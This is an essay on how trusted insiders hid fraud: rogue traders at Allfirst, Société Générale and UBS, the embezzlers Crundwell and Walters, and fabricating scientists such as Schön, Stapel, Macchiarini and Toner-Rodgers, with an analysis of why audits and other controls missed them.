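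The bank's main measure of Rusnak's risk also relied on information he could falsify. Allfirst used value at risk, which estimates a loss that should be exceeded only about 1% of the time. Its model generated 1,000 possible sets of market prices and took the tenth-worst result. The invented options lowered the figure because they seemed to offset his real bets. Rusnak lowered it further by listing trades he claimed to have made after the day's cut-off. The risk-control employee took that list from Rusnak's computer. Comparing it with the next day's recorded trades would have shown that these trades did not exist. AIB's staff later looked at 58 days and found such entries on 52.

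Auditors nearly found the fraud by chance in August 2000, when they sampled 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them properly. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fictitious, but the sample included only one option, which was genuine. Sampling two options would have given the auditors about a 75% chance of finding a fake, and sampling five would have raised it above 95%.

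Rusnak also kept his losses from showing up in daily payments. He did most of his real trading through accounts with two large banks, which combined his currency trades into a single settlement each month and asked for no collateral in between. His apparent profits did attract some attention. A management report showed currency trading revenue rising from $6.6 million to $13.6 million, but after a charge for the money he tied up at his own bank, overall trading income had grown by only about $1.1 million. His supervisor told him to use less of that money.

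Rusnak responded by selling genuine options for $300 million, which amounted to borrowing, and then entering fictitious trades to make it look as if Allfirst had bought them back. The cumulative loss rose from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million at the end of 2000 and $674 million at the end of 2001. The final loss of $691.2 million included $291.6 million of assets that did not exist and $397.3 million of debts missing from the books.

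### Société Générale: the trader hid his gains

Kerviel worked in Paris on a desk that traded simple listed products, including "turbo" warrants, which let customers bet on a share or an index with borrowed money. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, dates his first concealed positions to 2005. His whole desk had a limit of €125 million, but in 2007 he bet on falls in share indices with futures worth €28 billion at the end of June and €30 billion at the end of October.

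Those bets had earned a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion by the end of 2007, which he could not declare without revealing the size of his positions. In January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. Closing that position cost the bank €6.4 billion, and subtracting the earlier profit gives the loss of €4.9 billion.

The inspectors found that he used three techniques of concealment.

| What he entered | What it hid | Number found |
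|---|---|---|
| Fictitious trades that offset his real positions | Their risk, and the gains or losses on positions still open | 947 |
| Fictitious purchases and sales of the same quantity at different prices | Gains or losses on positions he had already closed | 115 |
| Temporary corrections to the value of his positions, called provisions | Gains within a calendar month | At least 9 |

On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the German company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. These entries created a false loss of €22.7 million and left him with no shares to explain.

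Kerviel timed the false entries to avoid the checks. The back office confirmed delayed-start trades only a few days before they took effect, so he used start dates well in the future and cancelled the trades before they were confirmed. For others, he entered "pending" instead of the other party's name, or named a subsidiary of the bank, whose records the accountants compared with the bank's only once a month. Controllers examined provisions only at the end of the month, so he removed his before then. Nobody monitored cancelled trades, and the inspectors thought that doing so would probably have exposed him.

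Kerviel's trading assistant worked in the operations division, separate from the front office, and was responsible for the first checks on Kerviel's trades. The assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and seven provisions of more than €50 million each, although provisions rarely exceeded €1 million. On 31 December 2007, he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the subject line "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". The inspectors put the true hidden profit that day at €1,487 million and concluded that nobody could have calculated a figure that close without knowing about the fictitious trades. They could not question the assistant because of a criminal investigation, and they left it to the courts to decide whether he had colluded.

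Supervision was weak too. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In the meantime, Kerviel approved the March results of his own main trading account. The new manager had never supervised traders and did not check the database of daily trades, which would have revealed the fraud.

Kerviel officially earned €43 million in 2007, six times as much as in the year before. He attributed €25 million of this to proprietary trading (trading for the bank's own profit), supposedly from arbitrage in competitors' turbo warrants, which he had begun only in July. The inspectors reconstructed that business trade by trade. They found that he and a colleague had taken positions worth €916 million and earned an average margin of 0.6%, or about €5.5 million. About €3 million of that was Kerviel's. To earn €25 million at the same margin, he would have needed positions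 of about €4.2 billion, more than four times what the two of them had traded. The rest of the €25 million came from unauthorised bets. For instance, he moved €39.3 million of his hidden profit into a portfolio that had lost €36 million on individual shares, which turned the loss into a small gain.

Even a manager who did not suspect fraud could have done a rough version of this calculation during the year, because it needs only the size of the positions and a typical margin. But €25 million made Kerviel only the 15th most profitable of the 143 proprietary traders in his division, which might have seemed impressive but believable.

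The inspectors counted 74 alerts, meaning e-mail exchanges in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. One trade was due to mature on a Saturday, and another, for €7 billion, had no real counterparty. The market-risk department raised 25 of the alerts but attributed them to recurring problems in recording trades on the computer systems.

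Control staff usually asked Kerviel for an explanation and accepted it. In January 2008 he told an employee who had queried eight large trades that "this materializes the give up of puts made late". She later admitted that she had not understood him. He cancelled the trades, the warning disappeared from the risk report, and a colleague of hers declared the problem solved. He used forged e-mails as supporting evidence at least seven times.

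According to the inspectors, control staff broke their written procedures in only three cases. The procedures required them to resolve discrepancies, and Kerviel did this for them by cancelling suspicious trades. If their job had been to find out why discrepancies arose, they would have treated a cancellation as another reason to ask questions.

Staff also overlooked the evidence in the cash deposits required for Kerviel's futures trades. Fimat, the subsidiary that handled the futures, sent a daily statement that divided the required deposits by account. One account contained only trades from Kerviel's main trading book, but the staff who received the statement didn't know this and never analysed the figures. From April 2007 his trades accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that his division had to place with Fimat in Frankfurt, and in early November the share reached up to 60%.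 A manager five levels above him received a monthly breakdown of the cost, but his closer supervisors did not.

The bank investigated itself, so its conclusion that no superior knew about the fraud deserves some caution. The parts of the report that embarrass the bank, such as the list of alerts, are more persuasive.

### UBS: the same pattern three years later

In 2011 Kweku Adoboli, a junior trader at the Swiss bank UBS in London, lost about $2.3 billion in unauthorised trades. Like Kerviel, he worked on a "Delta One" desk, which deals in products whose prices move one for one with the underlying shares or indices. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million for failures of care and risk control in this business between 1 June and 14 September 2011 (*Final Notice*, 2012).

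The regulator criticised UBS for failings much like those at Société Générale. UBS had not questioned the desk's growing revenue or strengthened the controls to match it, according to IBTimes UK's *FSA Imposes £29.7m Fine on UBS over Adoboli Rogue Trading Scandal*. WatersTechnology's *UBS Fined $47.5 Million for Rogue Trading Scandal* adds that the computerised risk system did not prevent unauthorised trades and that the trade-recording system had loopholes. Adoboli went to prison for fraud by abuse of position. The jury acquitted him of false accounting over fictitious orders, as Clifford Chance's *FSA update* (2012) notes, but the regulator found that he had concealed his trading in the bank's systems.

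### Would segregation of duties have been enough?

The official inquiry into Barings called clear segregation of duties fundamental to any effective control system. Separating them would probably have saved the bank, because if managers had removed Leeson from the back office when the auditors recommended it, his replacement there would have inherited account 88888 while the losses were still smaller than the group's capital.

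Segregation of duties did not save the other banks from large losses. Rusnak's fraud lasted about four years and Kerviel's two and a half, although other people had the job of checking their trades. Arguably, though, neither bank really practised segregation. Rusnak supplied the exchange rates for valuing his own positions, and Kerviel could enter provisions and approve his own results. On a strict definition, each of these was a breach, and closing the gaps would have prevented several of their methods.

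This reply works for checks the trader controlled, but not for checks whose warnings nobody properly examined. Many of the alerts at Société Générale came from independent employees who had found real anomalies in their own records and then asked the trader to explain them. Separating their jobs further from his would have made no difference as long as they accepted his word as evidence.

Segregating trading from the back office makes deception much harder. Leeson could hide his losses in an account he administered himself, while Kerviel had to make more than 1,000 false entries and keep cancelling them before anyone checked. That activity produced many of the alerts. When a separate back office stops a fraud in its first week, there is usually no public inquiry, so the famous cases are mostly ones in which segregation failed, and they make it look less effective than it is.

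Control staff who believe a trader are usually right. After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched its trading businesses for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs such as rapid profit growth and few days of holiday. They investigated 315 employees and concluded that none had used his methods. If that is correct, all 315 were false positives, at least for this kind of fraud. A bank cannot treat every anomaly as a crime, but it can ask the other party whether a trade exists, which is unlikely to harm an honest trader. When their banks finally made such calls, they exposed both Rusnak and Kerviel.

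A bank could also refuse to count a trade as reducing risk until someone other than the trader has confirmed it. This would sometimes overstate the risk of an honest trader's position for a few days, but it would have kept Rusnak and Kerviel from hiding the size of their bets with fictitious trades.

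## Embezzlers trusted as reliable, long-serving staff

Allfirst and Société Générale employed separate people to trade and to keep the books. In a small town or a family firm, only one person may understand the accounts, and if that person embezzles (steals money entrusted to them), they don't have to deceive a separate back office.

An embezzler rarely needs brilliant results. Most employers are content with a bookkeeper if the bills go out on time, the books balance and nobody complains, and a bookkeeper who is stealing can arrange all three.

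### How one employee ends up with every step

Imagine a dental practice whose receptionist takes patients' payments to the bank. If she pockets $500 in cash, the books still show that the patient owes it, and the bookkeeper will chase the patient for it. Then the bookkeeper retires. The dentist has never known the receptionist to make a mistake, so he asks her to keep the books too, and now she can mark the bill as paid. The books would then show $500 more than the bank received, which the dentist would notice when he compares them with the bank statement each month. But he hates that job, and eventually he gives it to her as well. Patients with questions about their bills already ask for her because she knows the answers.

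Each decision makes sense if the receptionist is honest. Together, they put her in charge of receiving the money, recording it and answering questions about it, so no one else has to find out about a discrepancy. A year without discrepancies also becomes weaker evidence of her honesty than it was when someone else kept the books. Now that she keeps them herself, they will balance whether or not she steals, so the likelihood ratio from the earlier Bayes calculation falls to about 1.

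### Rita Crundwell and the city of Dixon

Rita Crundwell started work in the finance department of Dixon, Illinois, in 1970, while still in high school. In 1983 she became comptroller, the official in charge of the city's finances. Dixon's roughly 16,000 residents had come to trust her to manage the town's money, according to Claims Journal (2012). Prosecutors said she handled all of it until her arrest in April 2012 (WQAD, *Rita Crundwell*).

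On 18 December 1990, after 20 years with the city of Dixon, Crundwell opened a secret bank account in the city's name. She called it RSCDA, for "Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account", and only she could withdraw money from it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* describes how she filled it. She moved money from the account that received Dixon's share of state taxes, and from other city accounts, into a genuine city account called the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote cheques from that fund to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer and deposited them in the secret account.

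On 8 September 2009, for example, she moved $150,000 from the city's sales tax account and $200,000 from another account into the Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque to "Treasurer" and deposited it in the secret account. To explain the payment, she made a false invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. She then transferred $225,000 to her horse-breeding company, which needed the money to cover a cheque for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

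Rita Crundwell, Dixon's comptroller, made 159 false invoices to show the city's auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. Examining the invoices may have felt like a process check, even though Crundwell controlled the evidence. The auditors could have asked the state whether it had billed Dixon, asked the banks for a list of every account in the city's name, or checked whether the sewer on the invoices existed. Going Concern's *Rita Crundwell* reports that the audit firm CliftonLarsonAllen settled with Dixon for $36 million in 2013 and that Fifth Third Bank, which held the secret account, would pay $3 million. A settlement doesn't establish how careless either firm was.

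Crundwell took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, when the theft peaked. The total was $53,740,394, or roughly $3,400 for each resident. The shortage was too large for a town of this size to miss, and Dixon had to cut its budget. Judged by the town's finances, her results were poor. But at budget meetings she blamed the economic downturn and late payments from the state. The plea agreement describes her thefts as "part of the reason" for the shortfalls, so the excuse may have been partly true. The council relied on her for both the figures and the explanation of why they were bad.

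Crundwell also collected the city's mail, which included the bank statements for the secret account. When she went on holiday, a relative or a colleague collected the mail and set hers aside. In February 2013 a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

### Harriette Walters and the Washington tax office

Harriette Walters held a more junior post, managing a unit in the District of Columbia's tax office that handled property tax adjustments. The District refunds property owners who overpay their tax. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal and local law enforcement officials announce arrests and raids* (2007), prosecutors alleged that Walters and other employees prepared or approved refunds based on false requests. The cheques went mostly to sham companies that her relatives controlled, such as "Helmet Plumbing and Heating". Investigators had by then identified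 more than 40 cheques, which averaged over $388,000 each.

Walters also had help from a bank employee, Walter Jones. He deposited 61 of the cheques, worth $17.9 million, and received at least $366,000 in return, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Bank Manager Sentenced to Over 6 Years in Prison* (2009). Walters pleaded guilty and faced an order to repay $48.1 million. Splinter's *DC Tax Collector “Spreading the Wealth” with $48 Million Stolen Property Taxes* reports that she was sentenced to 17½ years.

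Walters had much less to explain than Crundwell, who had to account for a shortage. *Case Study*, a book chapter on the fraud, points out that the District's annual budget had no line for property tax refunds, so nobody could see that refunds had exceeded what was planned. No property owner was waiting for the stolen money, so none had reason to complain. In the peak years, her scheme accounted for more than a third of the city's refund money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Probe*.

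That article describes an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which counted 239 fraudulent cheques over two decades and found almost no internal controls. External auditors had nevertheless concluded that critical controls were "operating effectively". *Case Study* calls the District's controls reasonably strong but adds that Walters herself oversaw them. WilmerHale's finding is more convincing, because a control does little to restrain the person who runs it and because the firm interviewed more than 70 people and reviewed documents on 26,000 refunds, as the Washington Examiner reports elsewhere.

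There is little sign that anyone found Walters's work exceptional. William McLucas, who led the investigation, said the tax office lacked a competent, well-trained workforce. In such an office, someone can become indispensable just by knowing how refunds work. Walters also used some of the money to win goodwill, writing cheques to colleagues for about $1.2 million in total and paying for tuition, rent and holidays. Her office knew her as "Mother Harriette", according to the Washington Examiner's *Accused leader was warned* (2007), and a few months before her arrest her bosses told her to stop giving lavish gifts. WilmerHale could not establish that any of the colleagues who took her money knew the refunds were fraudulent.

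### What 2,402 frauds can and can't tell us

Crundwell and Walters are famous because they stole so much. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) gives a broader picture, based on an online survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. Members were asked to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone defrauded their own employer. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

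Losses rose with the time the main perpetrator had worked for the employer.

| Time with the employer | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1 to 5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6 to 10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

This fits the idea that employers give long-serving staff more access and check them less. But long-serving staff are also more senior, and the median loss was $475,000 for owners and executives, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Long-serving staff have also had more time to steal.

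The table doesn't show that long-serving staff are more likely to steal, because the survey has no comparison group of honest employees. Staff who had been at their organisations for more than ten years accounted for 21% of the frauds. That would be less than their share if they made up 30% of all staff, but about twice their share if they made up only 10%.

The same problem affects the figures on past conduct. Of the perpetrators, 88% had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, and 85% had never been punished or dismissed for it by an employer. Even a perfect search of criminal records would have flagged only about one in ten, since 4% had a conviction and another 6% had been charged but not convicted. That is a good reason not to rely on such searches, but it doesn't show that these people were exemplary, because most honest employees have never faced a fraud charge either. A clean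 record may also just mean that a previous employer did not report a fraud. In this survey, 46% of the organisations did not refer the case to law enforcement.

Only 12% of perpetrators had received a poor performance evaluation before or during the fraud. Some of the other 88% probably had average reviews or none, so they can't all be counted as star employees. If 12% of honest staff also get poor reviews, a poor review doesn't help identify who steals. The survey is consistent with most embezzlers being ordinary workers whom nobody had a reason to doubt.

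Some of the behaviour the examiners reported sounds more suspicious. About 39% of perpetrators lived beyond their means, as did, it seemed, Crundwell, who owned about 400 horses on a salary of $80,000. Another 12% had control issues or were unwilling to share duties, and their frauds lasted a median of at least 18 months.

Unwillingness to share duties is a poor way to pick out thieves, though it makes sense as a warning sign because sharing duties would let someone else see the records. Suppose 100 of 10,000 employees steal, and 12 of those thieves are unwilling to share duties. Suppose 4% of the honest employees are unwilling too, perhaps because they are proud of their work or don't trust their colleagues to do it properly. Checking for this sign would flag 12 thieves and 396 honest people, so about 97% of those flagged would be honest, and it would miss the other 88 thieves. The examiners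 also described these people after deciding that they were guilty, when a habit that had once seemed conscientious could easily look sinister.

The examiners also attributed each fraud to a main weakness, choosing a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. These judgements have the benefit of hindsight too, since any successful fraud must have got past whatever controls there were. The differences between small and large organisations are perhaps more informative. Managers reviewed accounts or transactions in 41% of the victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees, against 79% of the larger ones. Skimming, which means taking money before anyone records it, occurred in 17% of cases at the small organisations and 6% at the larger ones. One would expect this kind of theft where a single person takes the payments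 and keeps the books, as in the dental practice.

### Mandatory leave

An employer that can't afford a second bookkeeper can still adopt a mandatory leave policy, which requires employees to stay away from work for a set period while somebody else does their job. The replacement opens the mail, answers complaints and sees the statements. A fraud that needs constant attention, like Rusnak's, in which he had to keep replacing invented options before they expired, may be discovered within weeks. Job rotation, which moves staff between posts, has a similar effect and lasts longer.

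An employee who never takes a day off can look dedicated. Refusing leave was an uncommon sign of fraud in the ACFE survey, but the median loss in cases where it occurred was $250,000.

Only 27% of the victim organisations had mandatory leave or job rotation. Their median loss was $65,000, against $128,000 at organisations without either, and their frauds lasted a median of 8 months instead of 12. These figures are encouraging but don't prove that the policy works. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct, for instance, had a median loss of $100,000, half the figure for those without one. A written code is unlikely to halve the amount people steal. Employers that write codes probably also manage their money better in other ways, and the same may be true of employers that enforce leave.

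The survey is also biased in the other direction, because it covers only organisations that had suffered a fraud. As with segregation of duties, it leaves out those where the policy prevented fraud, so the figures could understate the policy's usefulness. Testing this would require following similar organisations with and without the policy, including those where nobody stole anything.

Crundwell's case suggests that how an employer covers an absence matters as much as the absence itself. She had four weeks of paid holiday a year, and her fraud went unnoticed during them because whoever collected the mail put her letters aside. It came out during a longer absence in 2011, when the employee doing her job requested all of the city's bank statements. A replacement who did only the routine work, or who phoned Crundwell whenever something looked odd, would probably have found nothing.

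Leave might have done less to expose Walters, because each false refund was complete once someone had cashed the cheque and needed little upkeep while she was away. A replacement would have found only old refunds with plausible paperwork. To detect the fraud, someone would have had to check whether the people named on the cheques had ever overpaid their property tax.

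## Scientists and surgeons who fabricated breakthroughs

Harriette Walters's false refunds left cheques that an auditor could trace. A scientist who invents a measurement moves no money, and often nobody else has a record that would contradict the measurement. Other people judge the work mainly from the paper the scientist wrote and published.

### What reviewers and co-authors see

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually sends it to a few experts for peer review. They judge whether the methods suit the question, whether the conclusions follow from the figures and whether the work is new. They seldom see the raw data, handle the samples or meet the patients. Co-authors may see more, but in a large collaboration each often knows only their own part. A hospital recruiting a surgeon sees a list of publications and the surgeon's account of past operations. Prize committees mostly read papers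 that reviewers have already approved. All these people can endorse a result while relying on the same unchecked data.

Reviewers can also miss errors that anyone could look up. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a Canadian startup that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had checked more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The company said it had found hundreds of citations that AI models had invented or garbled, in at least 53 papers. Three or more reviewers had read each of these papers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the finding, and a false reference doesn't mean that a paper's results are false. But checking that a cited article exists takes a minute, and reviewers who don't do that are unlikely to reanalyse a laboratory's raw data, which can take days.

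### Jan Hendrik Schön's measurements

At Bell Labs, Schön reported creating an organic laser, the first plastic superconductor (a material that carries current without resistance) and a transistor (an electronic switch) made from a single organic molecule. According to Times Higher Education, some scientists thought he was certain to win a Nobel prize.

In May 2002 Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, led by the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley, to examine Schön's work. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that other people had supplied the starting materials but Schön had done nearly everything else alone, including making the devices, measuring them and processing the data. No co-author or colleague witnessed any of the most significant results.

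By then there was little left to examine. Schön had not kept proper laboratory records, and he had deleted virtually all his raw data files, reportedly because his old computer had too little memory. None of the working devices survived, because some had been damaged during measurement or in transit and others had been thrown away. An honest but careless scientist could have left the same gaps. Bell Labs' managers learned of some problems in the autumn of 2001 and at first attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*.

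The committee obtained electronic drafts of many of the papers. These still contained the processed numbers behind the figures, so the committee could compare curves in detail. It examined 24 allegations, drawn from complaints about 25 papers with 20 co-authors. Some concerned the same data appearing under the names of different materials or devices. Others concerned data too precise for a real experiment to produce, or results that contradicted known physics.

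Schön said he could have swapped whole data sets by honest mistake. In many instances, he also admitted reusing single curves and plotting mathematical functions as if they were measurements. He said he did this to give a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. For the plastic superconductor, identical curves appeared several times in one figure. He accepted that these data were invalid and could not explain where they came from.

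The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. It found six others troubling but saw no compelling evidence of misconduct in them, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs dismissed Schön, journals retracted a number of his papers, and he lost his doctorate in 2004, according to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*.

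The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. It had much more trouble deciding whether they had taken enough care, because physicists had no agreed standard for this. It rejected the view that each author is responsible for all of a joint project. That seems reasonable, since a chemist who grows crystals may be unable to check an electrical measurement. But readers who see several names on a paper may assume that at least two of those people watched the experiment, and in this case only one had.

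### Diederik Stapel's questionnaires

Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, managed to be the only person handling the data in a field where students normally collect them. According to the blog post *Sloppy science and Stapel* (2012), he told his students that he knew schools whose pupils would fill in questionnaires. He took over the data collection, threw the completed questionnaires in a bin and made up the results. He also took on tedious laboratory work that students would usually do, which must have looked generous.

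In October 2011, committees from the three universities where Diederik Stapel had worked announced that at least thirty of his articles contained fictitious data (University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report*). *Flawed science* (2012), the final report of the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, raised the number. Willem Levelt, who chaired one of the committees, later wrote in a letter to a psychology magazine that 55 of Stapel's 137 publications were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10. Ten dissertations by Stapel's doctoral students, who had analysed data he gave them, were also at least partly fraudulent.

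The committees blamed a failure of criticism in a culture of poor science, according to *Levelt* (2012) in Univers, Tilburg University's newspaper. An opinion article in the same paper, *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, objected that nobody had called physics sloppy after reviewers missed Schön's fraud. It argued that reviewers miss fraud because it is so rare that they don't think of it, because they see only isolated papers by the same person, and because fraudsters usually report highly plausible effects.

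The second reason explains a good deal about Schön, because a reviewer with only one manuscript could not see that a curve in it also appeared in another paper under a different material's name. The third fits Stapel better than Schön, some of whose results were startling. Both explanations could be partly true, since a field can have poor habits and also face a kind of fraud that good habits would often miss.

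### Why failed replication is a slow alarm

Scientists are supposed to face a further check because other laboratories can repeat their experiments. If a second team can't get the same result, something may be wrong with the original. But the second team may also have made a mistake, used impure materials or lacked a skill that the first team never wrote down.

Bayes' rule shows how much it matters if failed replications can be blamed on a delicate experiment. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of being fabricated, and fabricated results never replicate. If a competent laboratory would reproduce a genuine result half the time, each independent failure doubles the odds of fabrication, and after seven failures fabrication is more likely than not. If the experiment is so delicate that a competent laboratory would succeed only one time in twenty, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95,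 or about 1.05, and it takes 90 failures to make fabrication more likely than not.

A star's reputation makes readers more likely to make the second assumption. If they believe that Schön is unusually good at making devices, they expect others to fail, so the failures hardly count against him. The more exceptional a scientist seems, the less a failed replication reveals. The failures aren't independent either, since several laboratories may lack the same machine or the same trick. A team that has spent a year getting nothing may also prefer moving on to publishing a result that makes it look incompetent.

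Failed replications were especially hard to interpret in Schön's field. According to Beasley and colleagues, many of his key experiments depended on processing equipment that had given unparalleled results but no longer did so by the time of the inquiry. With no working devices and no raw data, the committee concluded that nobody could directly confirm or refute his claims. Even a failure on Schön's own equipment did not show that the original results were false. The committee based its findings on his figures and the data behind them, so it could judge that he had misrepresented the evidence without deciding whether every effect was unreal.

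Successful replication can also mislead. If a psychologist invents data for an effect that most colleagues already expect, the effect may still be real. Another laboratory would then confirm the finding, though the original experiment never took place. Replication tests the claim, which is what science mostly needs, but it only indirectly tests whether the author told the truth.

### Paolo Macchiarini's windpipes

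People other than the surgeon can see how a patient is doing after an operation. But surgeons elsewhere who are deciding whether to try a new operation usually have to rely on its description in a journal, and the surgeon who performed it may have written that description.

Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, and its affiliated hospital recruited Macchiarini in 2010. In 2011 and 2012 he replaced the windpipes of three patients there with synthetic ones coated in stem cells. Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case* records the first operation in June 2011, his description of it in *The Lancet* that November, and the deaths of all three patients. The second patient died in 2012, a few months after surgery. The first died in January 2014, and the third in March 2017, in an American hospital.

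The published accounts were much more positive. *Making body organs from stem cells*, a Mehr News Agency report from the time (in Persian), said that the first patient was in very good condition and that the second had died a few days earlier of unknown causes. It still presented the method as a promising step towards growing organs in the laboratory.

Even an honest article would have had a serious limitation, because five months after the operation nobody could know how the implant would perform after two years. The article gave the dates, so readers could have taken that into account, but they had no way to correct for false statements about the five months themselves.

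Karolinska Institutet's *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018) concerned six articles on the synthetic windpipes. The university concluded that they contained "fabricated and distorted descriptions" of the patients' conditions before and after surgery. The descriptions from before surgery mattered because the hospital had justified the operations as last attempts to save the patients' lives. The university found this justification lacking. It also found no ethical approvals or appropriate informed consent, and no reference to the animal experiments that should come before an untested treatment in humans.

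The hospital's own safeguards did so little partly because it classed these operations as care. Research would have needed advance approval from people outside the team. An external inquiry by Kjell Asplund concluded in 2016 that the operations had been research. The articles contained false information about ethical approval, which Sweden's national expert group on misconduct treated as misconduct in itself (Retraction Watch, 2017).

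Four doctors at the hospital, who could compare the articles with the patients, complained in 2014 that seven papers misdescribed the patients' condition and how well the implants worked. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct found in 7 papers by Macchiarini, says English write-up of investigation* (2015) reported their complaint and the conclusion of an outside expert, Bengt Gerdin, that all seven papers involved misconduct. Karolinska cleared Macchiarini in August 2015 and later reversed its decision.

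Three of the four doctors were co-authors of some of the papers they complained about. In 2018 Karolinska held one of the four responsible for misconduct, on the ground that reporting a problem doesn't free an author from blame. It examined 43 authors, held seven responsible, called 31 blameworthy and cleared five. The national expert group had found every co-author guilty, while the Bell Labs committee had cleared all of Schön's co-authors. The Swedish and Bell Labs findings may differ partly because some of Macchiarini's co-authors worked where the patients were. But the two Swedish bodies disagreed about the same articles, which suggests that the standard for co-authors' responsibility was still unsettled 16 years after Beasley's committee had looked for one. Co-authors also have a reason not to report a false paper, since they may be blamed for having signed it.

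Between December 2016 and October 2023, Karolinska and a new national misconduct board found misconduct in ten papers on which Macchiarini was an author. The sanctions varied, and when Karolinska ruled on one of these papers in January 2018, it could not discipline any of the guilty researchers because none still worked there (*Researchers found guilty of scientific misconduct*). In the criminal case over the operations, a district court gave Macchiarini a suspended sentence in 2022 for causing bodily harm to one patient and acquitted him over the other two. In June 2023 an appeal court convicted him of aggravated assault against all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Sweden's Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

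Journals took longer to correct the record. In October 2023 *The Lancet* retracted two articles about an earlier windpipe transplant, which Macchiarini performed in Barcelona in 2008. Murray and Wilmshurst, long-standing critics of the work, argue in *UCL's Research Misconduct Network* (2026) that the first article was false, and allege that in the 15 years before its retraction it led to further operations that killed patients. The wider network of misconduct they describe is also their allegation. According to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to 'soon investigate' two Macchiarini papers* (2026), the publisher Elsevier had still not begun to investigate two other Macchiarini papers as of August 2026, more than a year after two critics asked it to retract them, but promised to start "soon".

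### Aidan Toner-Rodgers and the unnamed company

In late 2024 many economists wanted to know whether AI would speed up scientific discovery, but they had very little data. Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to have plenty. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. The company had supposedly introduced the tool in three waves and chosen at random which teams went first, so he could compare scientists who had it with similar ones still waiting for it.

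He reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. The output of the best tenth of scientists rose by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. In a survey, 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

These results were welcome because they answered a question people cared about, with what looked like an ideal experiment. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that one of the student's mentors, David Autor, had hoped AI would narrow income gaps, and another, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, doubted it would do much for productivity. The results went against both views, which may have made them more believable, since people expect invented results to be neater. Witnesses cited the paper to Congress and *Nature* highlighted it before any journal had accepted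 it.

In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Autor and Acemoglu with doubts about the company and its tool rather than the statistics. The tool seemed too good for the date the company was said to have introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* later made a similar argument from the paper's breakdown of specialities. Very few companies do much research on materials as different as metal alloys and biomaterials, and its author could think of only four candidates, none a perfect fit.

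Economists often hide a company's name in exchange for its data, so the anonymity was unremarkable, but it kept readers from checking the claims with the company. Corning and 3M both told reporters that they had run no such experiment and had shared no data with Toner-Rodgers. Corning had already complained to a United Nations agency about the web address corningresearch.com, whose owner could send e-mails that seemed to come from the company. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address.

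In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It added that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT and that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public repository where he had posted it and from the journal he had submitted it to. MIT has not published its detailed findings, citing student privacy laws. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had only forged the agreement to use them, after the company tried to pull out. Denials from the two most likely companies make this hard to believe, though they don't rule out a third company.

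Earlier drafts also contained clues. One from April 2024 put the scientists in 421 teams, and one from September put them in 221. Between the two drafts, the reported share of idea generation that the tool automated fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Honest researchers also correct errors and change definitions, so these differences would have been reason to question the student, but not enough to conclude that he was dishonest.

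A figure from Toner-Rodgers's paper may still be circulating. In January 2026, Rock-Torcivia wrote in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that AI-assisted researchers were making 44% more material discoveries, and credited a market-intelligence firm. The figure and the wording closely match Toner-Rodgers's abstract. The article doesn't mention his study, so the match could be a coincidence, but more likely the claim lost his name as people repeated it.

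### No account to balance

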